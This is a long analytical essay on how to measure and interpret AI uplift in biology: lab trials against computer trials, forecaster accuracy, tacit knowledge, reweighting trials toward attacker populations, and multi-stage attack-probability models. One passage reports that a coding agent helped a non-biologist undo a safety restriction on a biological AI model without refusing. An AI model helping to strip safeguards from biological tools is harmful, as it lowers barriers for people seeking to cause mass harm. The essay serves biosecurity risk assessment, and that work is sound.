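A trial with experts would be harder to design. As the METR commentary points out, expert teams are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Research that could be misused also needs closer oversight. The commentary recommends piloting such trials now so that the methods are ready when decisions depend on them.

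## Whether gains on a computer predict gains in the laboratory

In mid-2025, AI helped novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer but made little measurable difference to what they achieved in a laboratory. These two results make up most of the evidence so far on whether uplift on a computer predicts uplift in the laboratory.

The table expresses the results as odds ratios so that they can be compared. Zhang and colleagues reported the overall odds ratio for their computer-based tasks. The other odds ratios are calculated from their published scores and from the success rates in the Active Site trial by Hong and colleagues.

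| Task | Where | Internet only | With AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight task sets | Computer | About 5% | Just over 17% | 4.2 |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | Computer | 5.1% | 27.7% | 7.1 |
| Cell culture | Laboratory | 55% | 69% | 1.8 |
| Virus production | Laboratory | 12% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Molecular cloning | Laboratory | 18% | 16% | 0.8 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | Laboratory | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

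All the laboratory odds ratios are below 2.6, the lower end of the 95% interval for the computer-based tasks. Some are very uncertain (the interval for virus production runs from about 0.7 to 4.1), but the interval for cloning ends at about 1.9, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Comparing the two studies is still a weak test of whether gains on a computer predict gains in the laboratory, because the studies differed in much more than the setting. Participants on the computer mostly answered questions that experts had already written in technical language, and they could give those questions to a chatbot unchanged. Participants in the laboratory had only a goal, so they had to notice that something was wrong, describe it and decide what to ask.

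The participants' backgrounds also differed. Ten people without a science background answered all of Zhang and colleagues' question sets, whereas half of the Active Site participants came from biological fields. The control group in the laboratory may therefore have needed a chatbot less.

The two studies offered many of the same models, but only 11% of Zhang and colleagues' participants used Claude Opus 4. Active Site's participants also faced fewer safeguards and had GPT-5 near the end. These differences should have helped Active Site's participants, so they are a poor explanation for the smaller gains in the laboratory.

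Trial-level validation, the method statisticians use for surrogate endpoints in medicine, requires each trial to measure the effect on both the surrogate and the final outcome. Here one study measured the effect on computer tasks and another measured the effect in the laboratory, so together they do not provide a single data point for this method.

The comparison also depends on which computer-based task one picks. Zhang and colleagues' 13-hour design exercise concerned the same general technique as the laboratory trial, and novices with AI did no better on it than controls. Someone who had looked only at that exercise would have predicted the laboratory result fairly well, but partly by luck, because the exercise had faults, including missing instructions and refusals by some models.

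Computer-based trials could still predict laboratory gains even if those gains are small. If laboratory gains were reliably a quarter as large as gains on a computer, researchers who knew that fraction could predict them very well from computer-based trials. One pair of mismatched studies can't show whether a stable fraction exists.

### What forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of each arm would complete all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the group as 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

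| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the results are weak evidence that forecasting skill helps more than knowledge of virology.

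The forecasters' main mistake was to overestimate the rate with AI. The true rate without AI could be as high as about 15%, so the median forecast of 12% may have been right. But the true rate with AI is probably below 13%, so the forecast of 27% and the superforecasters' 16% were probably both too high. The virologists instead greatly overestimated what novices could do without AI, though they expected the smallest proportional gain from it.

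These forecasts show what informed people predicted about practical work from the evidence of the time. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 had by early 2025 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Most forecasters reasonably expected that a novice with such a model would do much better in a laboratory.

Learning the result changed the forecasters' views of the danger only a little. Three months later, 65 of them gave new estimates of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters evidently thought that a fivefold gain in the laboratory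 would raise the risk of an outbreak, but by much less than fivefold.

### Missing tacit knowledge

AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, which depends heavily on skilled hands and eyes, and not at all with cloning, much of which is sequence analysis. We would expect the opposite if the gap arose mainly because chatbots can supply facts but not practical skill, which is a common explanation. The difference between the two effects could still be chance, so this is only a hint that something else is the main reason.

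The controls succeeded at cell culture without a teacher or a chatbot, which also counts against this explanation. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration conveys such skills better than text, which would explain why both arms rated YouTube so highly. But the controls could watch the same videos, so a chatbot could produce uplift only by adding something the videos lacked. The gain in the laboratory may have been small partly because the internet already teaches some practical skills quite well.

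### Wrong advice

Rodriguez and colleagues, from RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, looked for a different explanation in the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Their November 2026 analysis focuses on the start of the cloning task. Participants had to choose which of 17 pieces of DNA would fit together, and then a method for joining them. A person can make both choices on a computer before touching any equipment.

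Of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials, Hong and colleagues recorded 56 as choosing correctly. But many of those 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues redid the count based on what each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the cloning task | People left in the AI arm | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
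| Assigned to the AI arm | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right components | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Under the original coding, 12 of the 56 people who had the right components succeeded (21%), and the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. In the recount, 31 people used the wrong components or the wrong method, and 17 had both right but still failed. The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore up to 12 of 29 (41%).

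Even with better advice, the other 31 people might not have reached a 41% success rate. Those who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able, and might have done better at the bench for the same reason. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. If all 31 had chosen correctly and then succeeded 41% of the time, about 25 people in the AI arm would have completed the task, or 32%, compared with 18% of controls. If the 31 had succeeded half as often, the figure would have been about 24%. Correct advice could therefore have produced a visible gain, though a smaller one than Zhang and colleagues found on the computer.

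Errors in the AI arm explain the lack of uplift only if the models were no better than the internet as a guide to these choices. Hong and colleagues found that participants in the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but they based that finding on the original, more lenient coding.

In the recount, many people in the AI arm failed at a computer-based step, so a written test of that step might have predicted the trouble. Broader tests did not predict it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, for example, novices with AI beat controls on questions about molecular biology methods. Computer-based trials may predict laboratory results much better if researchers base them on the decisions people face in the laboratory.

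Rodriguez and colleagues also found that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models coped much worse with badly written prompts. They conclude that a trial with newer models could find more uplift. They are again predicting laboratory results from results on a computer, but their prediction has a better basis than most because it draws on the conversations of people who were trying to do the work.

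Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected less from newer models. After learning the 2025 result, they expected 7% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. Those figures look low if wrong advice was a major obstacle in 2025 and has since mostly disappeared. But cloning is only one of the three core tasks, and better advice about it would not help someone who fails at virus production.

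### Poor elicitation

Novices may also have failed to use the models' full abilities. They certainly fell short on the computer, where models working alone scored about 61% on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about research biology, and novices with AI scored 42%. But those novices still gained a great deal from AI, so this failure can explain the gap between gains on the computer and in the laboratory only if it was much worse in the laboratory.

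There are good reasons to think it was. Hong and colleagues point out that novices at the bench had to work out for themselves what to ask. Some participants in their trial barely used the models, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

Within the AI arm, though, neither heavier use nor uploading more images was clearly associated with success at cell culture. Earlier experience with language models did not clearly change the benefit of access either. But these comparisons were imprecise and mostly measured how much people used the models rather than how well.

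Poor elicitation and wrong advice are hard to separate, because a vague prompt that gets a wrong answer is an example of both. The older models had trouble with badly written prompts, which suggests that participants could have avoided some of the errors by asking better questions. They would also have needed to know when to trust the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher on computer-based tasks, but in the cloning task, deferring to a model that had chosen the wrong pieces would have led to failure.

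Predictions about future uplift depend on the cause of the gap. If wrong advice limited people's performance, newer models should produce more uplift in the laboratory. If people prompted the models poorly, uplift could grow as they get used to existing models, and newer models that tolerate bad prompts would also help. If people lacked practical skill, more accurate text would help much less.

### How much of a barrier is inexperience?

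SecureBio thinks that people concerned with biosecurity rely too much on would-be attackers' lack of practical experience. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the organization by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak in October 2026, argues that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. Simple manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without. Following a procedure reliably and recognizing common failures take weeks to months, and adapting a procedure to new conditions takes months to years. Only diagnosing unfamiliar failures always takes years. The paper says that the simplest path to misuse requires only the basic skills.

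Their evidence that ordinary people can learn these skills includes the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that US institutions awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a biological engineering competition, each year. Most of those students had teachers, equipment and colleagues, so the numbers are weak evidence that someone working alone could learn the same skills.

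The Active Site controls are a better test because nobody taught them the techniques. Within eight weeks, most of them managed micropipetting and cell culture, but fewer than one in five completed the cloning task or produced the virus. This supports Jia and colleagues on basic manual skills, and the low completion rate on the longer procedures is compatible with their estimate of weeks to months.

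Scholars who study past weapons programs object that this account of tacit knowledge is too narrow. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some of the knowledge belongs to teams and organizations, and that no single member has all of it. Experts have some unconscious knowledge that they can't write down and can pass on only by working beside someone for a long time. Written procedures also have to be adapted to local equipment, materials and even water, and a novice can't tell whether an AI system's suggested changes are right.

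Her strongest evidence is a Soviet weapon designed in Russia and produced at a facility in Kazakhstan. The facility's staff received detailed protocols and samples but could not make the weapon until scientists from the original team came to work with them. Production took five years to achieve, including three years of adapting the process to the new site. The staff cannot have lacked basic laboratory training, so this case is a real problem for the view that a correct protocol and a few weeks' practice are enough.

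But the Soviet Union was trying to produce a weapon for a state arsenal. Jia and colleagues are concerned with the simplest path to misuse, and they accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an attacker could cause serious harm without that judgement. The Soviet case involved a much more ambitious goal, and the Active Site trial gave people a working laboratory and separate, harmless tasks, so neither resolves the disagreement.

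The transcript analysis partly supports both sides. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that novices can't judge AI advice is consistent with the finding that 27 people used the wrong components. Jia and colleagues can point out that the error was in the models' explicit advice, which developers can correct, and that up to 41% of those with the right components and method succeeded in the laboratory despite having almost no experience. This evidence isn't enough to support Brent and McKelvey's claim that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons.

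A trial can at least make the dispute about novices more precise, and scholars on the skeptical side have reason to take part in designing one. Kathleen Vogel, who has also studied know-how in weapons programs, was on the Active Site trial's advisory board, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

### Testing the same people on paper and at the bench

A better trial would test the same people on a computer and then in the laboratory, with the same models and a harmless procedure. Researchers would randomly assign novices to use the internet alone, the internet and AI, or the internet and AI with help from an experienced user of language models who knows no biology. Everyone would first do written tasks taken from the procedure, such as choosing materials, writing a plan and diagnosing a failure from a photograph.

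The researchers would then randomize again, giving half of each group a plan that experts had checked and letting the other half keep their own. Everyone would carry out the procedure with the same access to AI as before, and assessors who did not know which group each participant was in would judge the physical result. The three explanations imply different results.

| Main obstacle | Expected result |
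|---|---|
| Missing tacit knowledge | Even people with a checked plan usually fail at the bench |
| Wrong advice | Plans written with AI contain the models' errors, and people with a checked plan succeed much more often |
| Poor elicitation | People with an experienced user's help write better plans than people with AI alone, and succeed more often with them |

More than one of these could turn out to be true, and the trial would give a rough idea of how much each contributes.

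For good statistical power, the trial should use a procedure that about half of controls complete. An 80% chance of detecting an increase in success from 50% to 70% would then require about 93 people per group, or roughly 280 across three groups. The same 280 people could also be used to compare checked plans with participants' own plans. Showing that a checked plan helps one group more than another would require many more people.

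The trial would also show whether a person's written score predicts their success in the laboratory, and whether AI's effect on written scores predicts its effect on laboratory success. To test the second, researchers would need several procedures and several AI models, to see whether the combinations of procedure and model with the largest written gains also have the largest laboratory gains. They would have to allow for chance differences between the groups, because if more of the able people were randomly assigned to the AI group, both gains would look larger.

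The written tasks must also be hard enough to distinguish between models, because a test on which every model scores almost perfectly cannot predict which model will help more in the laboratory. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, find that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult ones.

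The cost would be large but not unusual. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial also took a team of four more than a year. Most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once the participants are in place.

In its commentary, METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to validate the quicker tests that developers run before each release. Researchers could then recheck whether the quicker tests predict laboratory results as models change. Models change quickly, and four new frontier models came out during the Active Site trial.

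## How trial participants and conditions differ from real attackers

Researchers study volunteers in laboratory trials, no matter how often they repeat them, and real attackers may gain more or less from the same AI system. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a result transportable if researchers can combine it with data about a new population to work out the effect in that population without running another experiment.

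Their first example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the solution is to estimate the outcome for each age group in Los Angeles, then average the estimates according to New York's mix of ages:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z), summed over the age groups z.

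Here x is the treatment, do(x) means everyone gets it, y is the outcome, and the asterisk marks New York. The first factor in the sum comes from the trial and the second from New York's population statistics.

### Reweighting a trial by skill

The results of an uplift trial could be reweighted by skill instead of age. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate at a task from 5% to 6% and trained people's from 30% to 60%. If 90% of trial participants are novices, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5% without AI and 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 60% = 11.4% with it. If 70% of attackers are trained and the rest are novices, the same calculation gives 22.5% without AI and 43.8% with it.

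| Group | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 6% | 1.2 | 1 |
| Trained people | 30% | 60% | 2.0 | 30 |
| Trial, 10% trained | 7.5% | 11.4% | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Attackers, 70% trained | 22.5% | 43.8% | 1.9 | 21.3 |

The risk ratio rises only from 1.5 to 1.9, but the absolute gain is more than five times as large. Applying the trial's ratio to the attackers' success rate without AI would predict a gain of about 12 points, just over half the true figure.

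Reweighting also makes the estimate less certain, because it then depends mostly on the few trained participants. In a trial of 200 people, only 20 would be trained, ten in each arm. We would expect about three of the ten without AI to succeed and about six of the ten with it, which gives a risk ratio of 2 with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 5.9.

If a trial has no trained participants, its results can't be reweighted to represent trained attackers. Active Site's laboratory trial is close to this case because it admitted only novices. In that trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that AI's effect on cell culture depended on biology experience (P = 0.27). But 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point experience scale, so the analysis mostly compared novices with slightly more experienced novices.

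Nobody knows what share of attackers are trained, so the 70% is a guess. If the share is t, the gain in this example is 1 + 29t percentage points, which is about 4 points when t is 10% and 15.5 when it is 50%. Researchers could report results separately for each skill level so that readers can apply their own guesses about attackers.

### When reweighting gives the wrong answer

The formula works only if people with the same value of z respond the same way in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail with an example in which z is language skill instead of age. Suppose age determines how people respond to the treatment, and language skill is only correlated with age. New Yorkers with a given level of language skill may then be older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same level, so reweighting by language skill can give the wrong answer.

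Matching trial participants to attackers by biology degree could mislead researchers in the same way. The two groups would still not be comparable if recent laboratory practice determines how much AI helps, and most graduates who volunteer for trials have had recent practice while most graduates among attackers have not.

The simple formula also fails when the treatment changes z itself, as in Pearl and Bareinboim's example of a surrogate endpoint. AI might change the mix of attackers by encouraging people to try who otherwise wouldn't. Suppose that without AI there are 100 attackers, 70 of them trained, and that AI leads 100 more people, all novices, to try. The overall success rate would rise only slightly, from 22.5% to 24.9%, because most of the newcomers would fail. But the expected number of successful attacks would more than double, from 22.5 to 49.8.

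### Other differences and the likely errors

Trials also differ from attacks in their conditions. The table gives the likely direction of each error, though several depend on the attacker.

| Difference | In most trials | For an attacker | Likely error in the trial's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Novices, or experts working only on paper | Anything from none to a doctorate | Too low if trained people gain more |
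| Motive | Pay | Determination to cause harm | Uncertain, because determination also helps people without AI |
| Time | Hours to eight weeks | Possibly years | Too high if AI mainly saves time; too low if the task needs longer than the trial allows |
| Teamwork | Often individuals | Individuals or groups | Too high for groups that already have the skills they need |
| Money | Researchers pay for everything or set a budget | Often scarce | Absolute gain too high for poor attackers |
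| Fear of detection | None | Constant | Too high if attackers avoid monitored chatbots |
| Materials | Supplied, or not needed | Attackers must obtain them | Absolute gain too high, unless AI helps to obtain them |
| Safeguards | Often off | On, unless the attacker can remove them | Too high for well-protected models |
| Practice with AI | Often a few hours of training | Possibly years of daily use | Too low |
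| Models | Those available during the trial | Later models and agents | Too low |

Obstacles outside the trial can reduce the absolute gain without changing the risk ratio. Active Site gave its participants a working laboratory and a stock of materials. Suppose only a tenth of the attackers in the invented example could get these, with or without AI. Both success rates would fall to a tenth of what they were. The risk ratio would still be 1.9, but the gain would fall from 21 percentage points to about 2.

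Extra time helps people without AI too. In Active Site's trial, participants with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner than the controls. Under a tight deadline, that difference in speed can look like a difference in ability, although the controls might catch up if they had longer. On the harder tasks, eight weeks may have been too short for either group. The schedule allowed 156 hours in the laboratory, and Hong and colleagues barred participants from studying the tasks between sessions.

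Amazon's planning trial gave participants a single six-hour session to write a plan. Gupta and colleagues told their graders not to mark plans down for brief notes, because a real attacker might have weeks or months to prepare. This instruction makes allowance for missing detail, but not for what an attacker would learn in that time.

Motive is harder to imitate. Active Site offered hourly pay and a completion bonus, while Amazon gave each participant a page about an imaginary attacker's life and beliefs. Neither is likely to make people as persistent as someone who wants to cause harm. There is little evidence about how persistence affects uplift, but in the Active Site trial the risk ratio for cell culture was 1.28 among regular attenders and 1.25 among all participants. If regular attendance is a fair measure of persistence, the proportional uplift was not much larger for more persistent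 participants.

Active Site's participants worked alone, and they could read online forums but not post on them or message anyone. These limits may fairly represent the situation of an attacker who avoids asking people for help for fear of exposure. AI would be especially valuable to that attacker as a substitute for a colleague, provided that nobody was monitoring the conversation. Other attackers could ask an expert for help under some pretext. If controls could do the same, more of them might succeed, and the measured uplift would be smaller.

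### Working safeguards

A trial of a model without safeguards measures the help the model could give, but an attacker using the public version may get much less. The difference varies by model. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) asked several models the same legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about a third of them, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. Because the questions were harmless, these rates don't show which models would refuse an attacker. But they vary too much for a single adjustment to convert results without safeguards into estimates for the public versions.

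Safeguards can also change a trial's result for the same model. A pre-release Amazon model produced enough uplift in planning radiological attacks to exceed the company's threshold. Amazon then gave the model further safety training and updated its content filters, and it no longer exceeded the threshold in follow-up testing.

For open-weight models, the result without safeguards is usually the better guide, because users can modify the model to remove them. For a model that only its developer can run, the same result is closer to an upper limit on the help an attacker with the participants' skill and tools could get. An attacker could realistically get that much help if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model.

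### Novices or trained people

Many people who worry about catastrophic attacks think trials should focus on trained people. Someone with partial expertise may lack only one or two pieces of knowledge, which AI could supply. Trained people also know what to ask and are better at spotting wrong answers, so they should benefit from a new model before novices do. If so, a developer that waits for novices to succeed will recognize the risk too late. Some past attackers were highly trained. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from a senior US biodefense researcher.

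Novices, however, are far more numerous than trained people. In the invented example, AI adds 30 percentage points to a trained attacker's chance of success and one point to a novice's, so it would add as many successes, on average, across 30 novices as it would for one trained attacker. At the 2022 rate that Jia and colleagues cite, US institutions would award about 4 million biology degrees in thirty years, enough for roughly one American in 85. If graduates and novices were equally likely to attempt an attack, novices would account for nearly three quarters of the additional successes. If graduates were three times as likely to attempt one, novices would account for slightly less than half.

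This calculation counts every graduate as trained, which overstates their number, and its success rates are invented. But it shows that the dispute is partly about two unknowns, the two groups' relative gains from AI and their relative willingness to attack. Even if novices account for most of the additional risk, trials with trained participants could still give the earlier warning.

Gupta and colleagues chose to study novices with a little knowledge. Participants in the biological part of Amazon's trial needed at least one relevant college course but could not have completed a major or minor in the field. The researchers say that people with no training could not act on a model's guidance, and that more skilled people can already plan or carry out attacks without it. They add that including skilled people would inflate the measured uplift, because their existing ability would be mistaken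 for the model's help.

The last argument is mistaken, because a control group of equally skilled people accounts for existing ability. If skilled people showed a larger measured uplift, the most likely reason would be that AI helped them more. It is also doubtful that a biology graduate can already carry out an attack, since none of the PhD-level biologists in Anthropic's virus-protocol trial wrote a complete protocol, with or without AI.

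The evidence on who gains first is mixed. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did, but the experts had a version that refused less often. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI mostly outscored experts, but the novices had more time. When a model can supply the whole answer, novices may gain at least as much as experts because they start with so little knowledge. Expertise should matter more when the user has to judge an uncertain answer or adapt it to events in a laboratory, but no published trial has tested this.

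### Why expert laboratory trials are hard to run

All published evidence from controlled trials with experts comes from tasks done on a computer. In its commentary, METR says that the Active Site trial directly tested only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work, and that trials with experts would be harder to recruit for, score and oversee.

Experts also differ from one another much more than novices do. A recent PhD and a professor with 20 years of experience in virology both count as experts but may have little else in common. These differences add noise to the results, so a trial that compares separate groups needs many experts.

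In a crossover trial, each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order. Each person serves as their own control, which removes much of the noise. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of ρ, a crossover trial needs only (1 − ρ)/2 times as many participants as a trial with separate groups to reach the same precision. With a correlation of 0.6, 20 experts would be as informative as 100 split into two groups. But the two tasks must be equally hard, and experts who use AI first may apply what they learned from it to the second task.

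In Amazon's trial, the crossover group always planned without the model first and then had another four hours to revise the plan with it. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement could have come partly from the extra time.

The most useful laboratory trial might recruit people between the two extremes, such as recent biology graduates and laboratory technicians. They are easier to find than senior virologists, and their success is easier to define because they can work on established procedures. If Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest forms of misuse require only basic laboratory skills, these graduates and technicians already have much of what an attacker would need.

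### How agents can make a chat-based trial out of date

In most uplift trials, a person asks a chatbot questions and then acts on the answers. An AI agent can do much of the work itself, including writing and running code. Pearl and Bareinboim mention related work on predicting the effect of one version of a treatment from trials of another version. Using the results of a chatbot trial to predict the effect of agents raises the same problem, even if the participants closely resemble attackers.

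Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe a small demonstration in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by the research organization GovAI. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used the agent Claude Code to undo part of a safety restriction on a specialized biological AI model. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused. Righetti and colleagues say the agent did "all the hard parts". Black, who has the relevant expertise, had spent several weeks on similar work.

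This was a single attempt without a control group, so it can't measure uplift. Lukosiute had engineering skills that most novices lack, and could use published code that did not exist when Black did the work. On fresh test data, the modified model's improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Righetti and colleagues think this modification adds little danger because better models are already public.

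Even so, a chat-based trial could have missed this kind of help, because a novice who had to understand and carry out each step from written advice might have given up. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices often scored lower than the models did alone, which suggests that people get less out of a model when they have to ask the right questions and choose among its answers. An agent that completes the task itself avoids much of that loss.

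Results about computer work will therefore probably go out of date sooner than results about manual work. In Active Site's cloning task, Rodriguez and colleagues found that many people failed because they chose the wrong pieces of DNA, a choice an agent could make for them. Keeping cells alive still requires someone at the bench, or a laboratory with suitable robots.

Developers and governments have begun to test agents more directly. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether agents can recreate specialized biological tools from limited information (AISI, *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). Another test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out on its own (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). Neither is an uplift trial, because no people take part. But if an agent can do a task that trial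 participants with a chatbot could not, the earlier trial probably understates the help now available.

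## From better performance on steps to a completed attack

A trial might recruit the right people and give them the tools that attackers will really have, but someone would still need to turn its result into an estimate of risk. The usual starting point is

expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

Suppose ten people a year attempt an attack, each has a 0.36% chance of success, and a successful attack kills 1,000 people on average. The expected harm is 10 × 0.0036 × 1,000 = 36 deaths a year. Doubling any one of the three terms would raise it to 72.

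An uplift trial helps estimate only the probability that an attack succeeds, and usually only part of that. It can't show whether AI leads more people to try, because the researchers decide how many people take part, or how much harm a successful attack would do. A trial with a fixed task also can't show whether AI leads attackers to choose a different plan, which can change both the probability of success and the harm. If AI led them to choose a plan that was half as likely to work but ten times as deadly, expected harm would rise fivefold even though fewer attacks succeeded.

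### A chain of stages

The probability of success is itself a product, because an attack needs several stages to go right. Take an invented chain of five stages at which attackers succeed 50%, 30%, 20%, 40% and 30% of the time, and assume for now that success at one stage is unrelated to success at the others. The overall success rate is

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0036, or 0.36%.

If AI doubles the success rate at one stage, the chance of a completed attack also doubles, from 0.36% to 0.72% (a risk ratio of 2). A trial of the third stage alone would show a gain of 20 percentage points, from 20% to 40%, but the chance of a completed attack would rise by only 0.36 points because the other four stages must also succeed.

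Multiplying the probability of success at any stage by a given factor multiplies the overall probability by the same factor, but adding a given number of percentage points has a larger effect at harder stages. Ten extra points at the first stage, from 50% to 60%, multiply the overall probability by 1.2, while ten at the third, from 20% to 30%, multiply it by 1.5. The hardest stage also has the most room for improvement. Making the first stage certain would double the overall probability, while making the third certain would multiply it by five.

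Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain like this to ask which attackers are the most dangerous. Each attacker in their model has a level of "power", and the chance of success at each stage rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for weak attackers to near one for strong ones. Weak attackers far outnumber strong ones, following a power law. In the model, when the chain is long, a successful attacker was probably a powerful one. As the number of stages falls, weak attackers quickly become the more likely source of a successful attack.

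AI help with one stage of an attack can shift most successes from strong attackers to weak ones, as a simplified example shows. Suppose there are 10,000 weak attackers for every strong one, and that weak attackers succeed at each stage 10% of the time and strong ones 90%. With five stages, the weak attackers achieve 10,000 × 0.1⁵ = 0.1 successes on average and the strong one achieves 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so about 86% of successes come from the strong. If AI makes one stage certain for everybody, four stages remain, and the weak attackers achieve 1.0 successes and the strong one 0.66. The total rises by a factor of only 2.4, but most successes now come from the weak.

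### The same factor at every stage

AI might help at every stage instead of one. The Active Site trial's pooled risk ratio for a single laboratory task was 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Nobody has shown that this figure applies to the stages of an attack, but applying it to all five shows how quickly a modest effect can grow:

- The central estimate is 1.42⁵ ≈ 5.8, which would raise overall success from 0.36% to about 2.1%.
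- The lower limit is 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.22, which would cut success to about 0.08%.
- The upper limit is 2.62⁵ ≈ 123, which would raise success to about 44%.

The last figure is too high because a factor of 2.62 would push the success rates of the first and fourth stages above 100%. With both capped at 100%, overall success is about 32%, or 90 times the original rate.

This range is so wide because one uncertain estimate is raised to the fifth power, and if that estimate is too high for one stage, it is probably too high for the others. With five separate estimates of 1.42, each equally uncertain and with unrelated errors, some of the errors would cancel and the interval for the total would be roughly 1.4 to 24.

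Expected harm depends on the average over this uncertainty, and the high values pull the average up. If the uncertainty about the factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average success rate after capping is between 5% and 6%, more than twice the central figure. Using only the central estimate in the harm formula would therefore understate the expected harm, even though the trial is also compatible with AI making attacks less likely to succeed.

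### Shared skill, repeated attempts and stages AI cannot help with

The calculation so far assumes that success at one stage is independent of success at the next, but someone who is good at one stage is probably good at others. In the Active Site trial, if the controls' successes at the three core tasks had been independent, about 1.2% of them would have passed all three (0.553 × 0.18 × 0.12), or roughly one person in the group of 76. Five did, presumably because the same careful and persistent people tended to pass every task.

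In the invented chain, some attackers can be more skilled than others at every stage without changing the average success rates. Suppose a fifth of attackers are skilled and succeed at the five stages 90%, 80%, 60%, 90% and 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 40%, 17.5%, 10%, 27.5% and 17.5% of the time. Overall success is then 6.2%, compared with 0.36% if every attacker had the average rates, and nearly all of it comes from the skilled fifth. AI has less room to multiply their chances because they already do well. If AI multiplies success at each stage by 1.42, up to a maximum of 100%, skilled attackers reach that maximum at four of the five stages. The overall rate rises to 17%, which is 2.8 times as high, rather than 5.8 times.

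Repeated attempts have a similar effect. An attacker who succeeds on 20% of attempts and can try three times has about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of succeeding at least once. With three tries at every stage, the original chain succeeds about 14% of the time without AI and 37% with it.

| Assumption | Without AI | With AI (factor of 1.42) | Risk ratio | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
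| Unrelated stages, one try each | 0.36% | 2.1% | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| AI helps at only two stages | 0.36% | 0.73% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| A skilled fifth of attackers | 6.2% | 17% | 2.8 | 11 |
| Three tries at every stage | 14% | 37% | 2.6 | 23 |

Shared skill and repeated attempts both lower the risk ratio but raise the absolute gain. An analyst who knows only that the ratio has fallen from 5.8 to 2.6 might conclude that AI matters less, even though it is adding more than ten times as many successes per hundred attempts.

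Three tries per stage may be too generous. Some failures end the whole attempt because the attacker runs out of money, gets hurt or gets caught. People who fail for lack of ability will probably fail again. Active Site's success rates already include repeated tries, so adding more would partly double-count them.

A stage that AI cannot help with keeps its original success rate. If AI helps at only two of the five stages, the overall multiple is 1.42² ≈ 2.0, with a range from 0.55 to 6.9. That range is much narrower than the one for all five stages, so deciding which stages AI affects matters at least as much as measuring its effect precisely.

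Such a stage also limits the overall success rate. If AI perfected the other four stages in the original chain and left the last at 30%, at most 30% of attempts could succeed. If the last stage had a success rate of one in 10,000, perfecting the other four would still multiply the overall success rate by 83, but only to one in 10,000. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that when stages are unequal, the most difficult one is the main limit on attackers.

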